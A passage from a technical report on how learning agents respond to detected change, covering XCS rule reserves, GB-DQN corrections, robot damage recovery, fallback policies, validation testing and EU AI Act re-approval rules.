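If a closer inspection wastes 1 unit of reward after a false alarm and saves 100 after a real change, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real change is above 1 per cent. A reset that wastes 500 units or saves 500 is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. After a single alarm, when the probability is 9 per cent, the agent should therefore inspect but not reset. Even at 90 per cent, a milder response than a reset may repair the damage and lose less reward.

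### Learning faster after a detected change

Reichhuber and Tomforde's research agenda includes several responses to an alarm. In their approach, which they call active reinforcement learning, the agent monitors what it knows and adjusts how it learns. They propose that XCS should raise its learning rate when it detects drift and keep the rate low where its knowledge has settled, so that noise does not disturb that knowledge. The rate could also differ between regions of the input space.

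In the earlier example with a noise standard deviation of 100, a learning rate of 0.02 took 149 updates to absorb a jump. After an alarm, the agent could use a rate of 1 for the first payoff, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on until the rate is back at 0.02. Until then, the prediction is the plain average of all payoffs since the alarm. After ten payoffs, the prediction no longer depends on its old value and has a standard deviation of 32. At a constant rate of 0.02, it would still be off by 82 per cent of the jump on average.

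After a false alarm, the same schedule raises the typical error from 10 to 100 after the first payoff. The error falls to 32 after ten payoffs and 14 after fifty, so the damage is temporary. The agent can also reduce the damage by raising the rate only for the situations in which the alarm arose.

Reichhuber and Tomforde want to control exploration in the same way, with a high rate after a change and none once the rules have converged. They cite a similar 2003 method by Schweighofer and Doya, which compares the average reward over a short and a long period and increases both learning and exploration when the two differ by more than a threshold. Hansmeier's error-driven exploration for XCS later tested part of this idea, but it has no separate change detector, so it does not show how well exploration triggered by an alarm would work.

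Because exploration can break a part that is already damaged, the agent should first rule out such damage.

### A reserve of deleted rules

Reichhuber and Tomforde also propose an external memory for the rules that XCS deletes. When the agent detects a change, it can check whether any deleted rules fit the new conditions. They expect this to work best when an environment alternates between a few conditions.

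Suppose a heating system's summer rule predicts a payoff of 600, its stored winter rule predicts 250, and payoffs have a standard deviation of 100. If winter conditions have returned, each payoff raises the log odds of the winter rule by 3.5²/2 ≈ 6.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 450. One or two payoffs are usually enough to choose between the rules, while relearning at a learning rate of β = 0.2 takes 14 updates to remove 95 per cent of the error.

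The gain is larger for rare situations. If the winter rules fit in several common situations, the agent can restore the whole winter set, including the frozen-pipe rule it may not need until January. But a match in one situation is weak evidence, because a broken valve in July might lower the same payoff.

The reserve would also make deliberate forgetting safer. Reichhuber and Tomforde's "constructive forgetting" means choosing knowledge to remove so that new behaviour can develop, even if the removed rules are not bad. Suppose an old rule with a fitness of 0.9 predicts 1,000, and a new rule with a fitness of 0.1 correctly predicts 0. The fitness-weighted average is 900, so the old rule dominates until further updates correct it. Moving the old rule to the reserve changes the prediction to 0 immediately, and the agent can bring the rule back if the alarm turns out to be false.

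There is little direct evidence for these two proposals. The agents described earlier that keep a separate model for each condition use the same principle as the reserve, but they store whole models instead of individual rules. Görlich-Bucher and Hähner tested a narrower form in their factory simulation. Their cache keeps an expert's answers even after XCSF has deleted the rules it learned from them, so the program does not have to ask the same question twice.

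### Old rules and old answers

An agent can also let rules expire at a certain age, which requires no alarm. Suppose the correct prediction for a situation changes at random, on average once in 100,000 steps. A rule that is 10,000 steps old is then still valid with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. Deleting every rule at that age would discard about nine valid rules for each outdated one, nearly the same ratio as resetting at every alarm. Re-testing a rule when it expires, and deleting it only if it fails, makes more sense.

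Görlich-Bucher and Hähner proposed such re-tests but did not try them, and their cache of expert answers could make the re-tests fail. The cache returns a stored answer whenever the differences between the current and stored readings add up to less than 0.2. If the hardware has changed since the expert answered, the re-test will compare an outdated rule with an outdated answer and wrongly confirm it. A re-test therefore has to bypass the cache, and the system should mark the stored answers as doubtful after an alarm.

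The roadmap's proposal to ask a human has the clearest later test. Reichhuber and Tomforde suggest that the agent ask for feedback on unfamiliar situations within a fixed budget, and model when people are available and how much they know. Görlich-Bucher and Hähner's factory simulation is evidence that a learner can limit its questions, but it used a simulated expert, so it did not test the parts of the proposal that deal with real people.

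In the example with hourly tests, asking a technician about each alarm would mean only about 11 questions in 1,000 hours. If the technician judges 95 per cent of both healthy and faulty machines correctly, their agreement with an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.95/0.05 = 19. For a first alarm, this raises the probability of a fault from 9 to 64 per cent, which is enough to justify a repair visit but probably not a reset.

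### Damage recovery from a stored map

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret, 2015) gives a well-known example of stored knowledge helping a robot after damage. Before the six-legged robot went into use, an evolutionary search in simulation built a map of about 13,000 gaits that differed in how much each leg touched the ground. The map recorded a predicted speed for each gait.

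After damage, the robot tries the most promising gait, measures its speed and corrects its predictions for similar gaits before choosing another. Suppose it predicts 0.30 metres per second for one gait but measures only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.20. If a second gait has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, its predicted speed falls by 0.8 × 0.20, from 0.28 to 0.12. The prediction for a third gait, with a similarity of 0.1, falls only from 0.25 to 0.23, so the robot tries that gait next. The search ends when a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

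The robot found a working gait in less than two minutes with broken or missing legs. It did not have to identify the damage, because it moved away from gaits that relied on the damaged leg when they performed poorly. A false alarm also causes little delay. If the predictions for the healthy robot are accurate, the first gait performs as expected and the search ends after one trial.

The method can only find behaviours similar enough to something in the map. It also needs a measurement of speed that the damage has not affected. Later work removed other limits. In 2018, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret combined the map with planning, so that the robot could learn while walking to its goal instead of returning to the start after each trial. In 2020, Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret gave the robot several maps for different conditions and had it select the one that best fitted its own movements.

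### Correcting an old value function

A neural network has no separate rules to put aside, but an agent can freeze the whole network and learn a correction to it. Lee and Lee (2025), in *GB-DQN*, apply this to deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return Q(s, a) from taking each action in each state. After a change, a new network h learns the residual

r + γ·max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q_old(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent then uses Q_old + α·h, where α is a weight. If the old value is 20 and new experience implies 14, the correction should be −6. If the alarm was false, or if somebody repairs the fault, removing h restores the old values exactly.

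Lee and Lee prove that such an addition reduces the squared error on the recorded data if h correlates with the residuals and α has its best value. The reduction is

(Σ r_i·h_i)² / Σ h_i²

where r_i is now the residual of transition i. With residuals of −6 and −2 and corrections of −5 and −1, the squared error falls from 40 to 0.6. But the targets in this calculation contain the old values. When the values change, so do the targets, and the proof does not cover the new error. It also does not show that the agent will earn more reward.

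Lee and Lee changed gravity, mass, force or friction in three simulated tasks at fixed episodes and later restored the original physics. They gave GB-DQN the times of the changes, so it did not have to detect them. The table shows average returns over five runs with the reported standard deviations. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Ordinary DQN | GB-DQN | Reset at each change |
|---|---|---|---|
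| Acrobot | −154.8 ± 85.6 | −140.2 ± 88.5 | −264.6 ± 130.8 |
| MountainCar | −176.3 ± 9.4 | −173.7 ± 17.5 | −193.2 ± 7.5 |
| Hopper | 19.9 ± 40.0 | 20.2 ± 32.6 | 16.3 ± 32.6 |

GB-DQN had the highest average in all three tasks, but its lead over the ordinary network is small. If the standard deviations describe differences between runs, the 15-point lead in Acrobot is about a quarter of its standard error. Unlike the ordinary network, GB-DQN also favoured recent experience when choosing training data, so its lead may not come from the corrections.

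The evidence that resetting harms performance is somewhat stronger. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent that reset scored 17 points less than the ordinary network, a difference of about three standard errors. The Hopper results show little about preserving skills because the simulated robot fell almost immediately under every method. It earns about 1 point for each step it stays upright, so a return of 20 corresponds to about 20 steps.

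### Switching to fallback rules and retraining

Networks and factories often cannot stop while an agent relearns. In Ameur and colleagues' framework for mobile networks, an alarm first activates a simple rule-based policy that overrides the agent. The system then retrains the agent on a mixture of reference data and recent data, monitors whether training has converged, and puts the agent back in control.

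Ameur and colleagues tested only the detector and reported no results for the fallback policy or the retraining. The detector caught 92.6 per cent of the drift, and 88.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. Together with its accuracy of 90.6 per cent, these figures imply that about 49 per cent of the test data contained drift and that the detector wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of the healthy data.

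Drift would be much rarer in most real networks. If drift were present in one check in 1,000, with the same detection and false alarm rates, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be real. The system would then repeatedly switch to its fallback rules and retrain unnecessarily. The design needs a step to confirm the alarm before retraining.

Mixing old and new data can also weaken retraining. Suppose a motor's effectiveness has fallen from 1 to 0.6, and half the training data come from before the fault. A model fitted to all the data will estimate about 0.8. The cart from the earlier examples would then command u = −x/0.8 and leave a quarter of its error after each step, compared with none if the estimate were correct. Old data are useful for parts that have not changed, so the agent should select data by part as well as by date.

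The fallback policy will make the same mistake as the agent if it reads the same faulty sensor. It also produces limited data, because a cautious controller never gives large commands, so its data doesn't show how the worn motor responds to them. The agent may need some planned probes before it can relearn the motor's response across the full range of commands.

### Relearning a task because a sensor drifted

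Retraining can succeed by every available measure and still be the wrong response. Suppose an agent moves a cart to drill holes at position 0 and earns a reward for each hole that a separate camera measures within 0.1 of that position. The cart's position sensor drifts until it reads 0.2 too high. The policy still stops the cart where the sensor reads 0, but the cart is really at −0.2. The holes are now too far off to earn a reward, and the drop in reward sets off an alarm.

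If the agent concludes that its task has changed, it will learn to stop at a reading of 0.2, which makes the holes correct and returns the reward to normal. But every other skill that depends on the sensor will still be wrong. For example, the agent may avoid a wall at −1 by never going below a reading of −0.95. That reading now corresponds to a true position of −1.15, so the cart will hit the wall the next time a job takes it to that end.

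When a technician repairs the sensor by recalibrating it, the retrained policy stops the cart at a true position of 0.2, and the holes fail inspection again. The agent may then relearn the task it originally knew.

The agent could have avoided these problems by driving the cart slowly against a mechanical stop at a known position of 1 before retraining. A reading of 1.2 would suggest that the sensor has drifted, while a reading of 1.0 would suggest that the target or the camera has moved. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the two readings are four standard deviations apart. If the sensor has drifted, subtracting 0.2 from every reading corrects both the drilling and the wall limit, but the agent has to repeat the check because the sensor may keep drifting.

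When no such test is available, the agent should save the old policy and record which sensor calibration the new one was trained with. After any maintenance, it can try the old policy first.

### Testing a changed policy before it returns to work

An easy first check is to run the new policy on recorded observations without letting it control the machine. This can reveal commands outside the safe limits, but it does not show how the machine would have responded.

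A simulator can show how the system responds to a rule. Reichhuber and Tomforde describe an earlier traffic-control system that ran its genetic algorithm only in simulation, so the live controller used only rules that had passed a test there. After a fault, the simulator must also model the fault; otherwise, rules will be tested against a healthy machine.

The test should also cover the machine after its next repair, since a policy adapted to a worn motor can become unstable with a new one. For the cart, this happens if the worn motor's effectiveness was 0.5 or less, and the agent must then switch policies as soon as the motor is replaced.

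Live trials come last, with the fallback policy ready to take over. If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 failure-free trials, and showing that it is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. That many trials are impractical for each update, so engineers have to create the rare dangerous situations deliberately.

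Comparing rewards also takes time. The agent needs about 390 episodes with each policy to detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations with 80 per cent probability at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The trials should include tasks that the fault did not affect, because retraining can worsen performance on them. The agent can then resume the tasks it has passed and abstain from the others, as Nguyen and Huynh's method does.

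Behdin and colleagues recommend that an agent never stop learning. Such an agent has no final policy to test, but engineers can test copies of it at intervals and limit how much it may change between tests.

### Approval under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a retrained system may also need a new conformity assessment. Systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk must pass this check against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, paragraph 4 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using the system.

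Under the amended AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that changes in a system that keeps learning are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them.

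Whether relearning needs new approval therefore depends largely on what the provider planned. If the first assessment describes the likely responses to an alarm, such as a fallback policy and a motor correction between 1 and 2, using them would probably not be a substantial modification. Retraining for a machine that nobody anticipated would need a new assessment if it affected compliance or changed the system's purpose.

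In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) treats routine retraining on fresh data as a borderline case of substantial modification, but considers an update unlikely to be substantial if it follows a change plan declared in advance. Even a planned update can affect other systems. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital system that rates patients' surgical risk receives such an update. A second system, which uses the ratings to set its alarm thresholds, may then perform worse although nobody has modified it. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

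The duty has little practical effect yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk classification and the requirements that an assessment checks. These apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a major redesign after an alarm could bring an older system under the Act.

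Most factory robots will follow a different route because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 43 is not among them. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.
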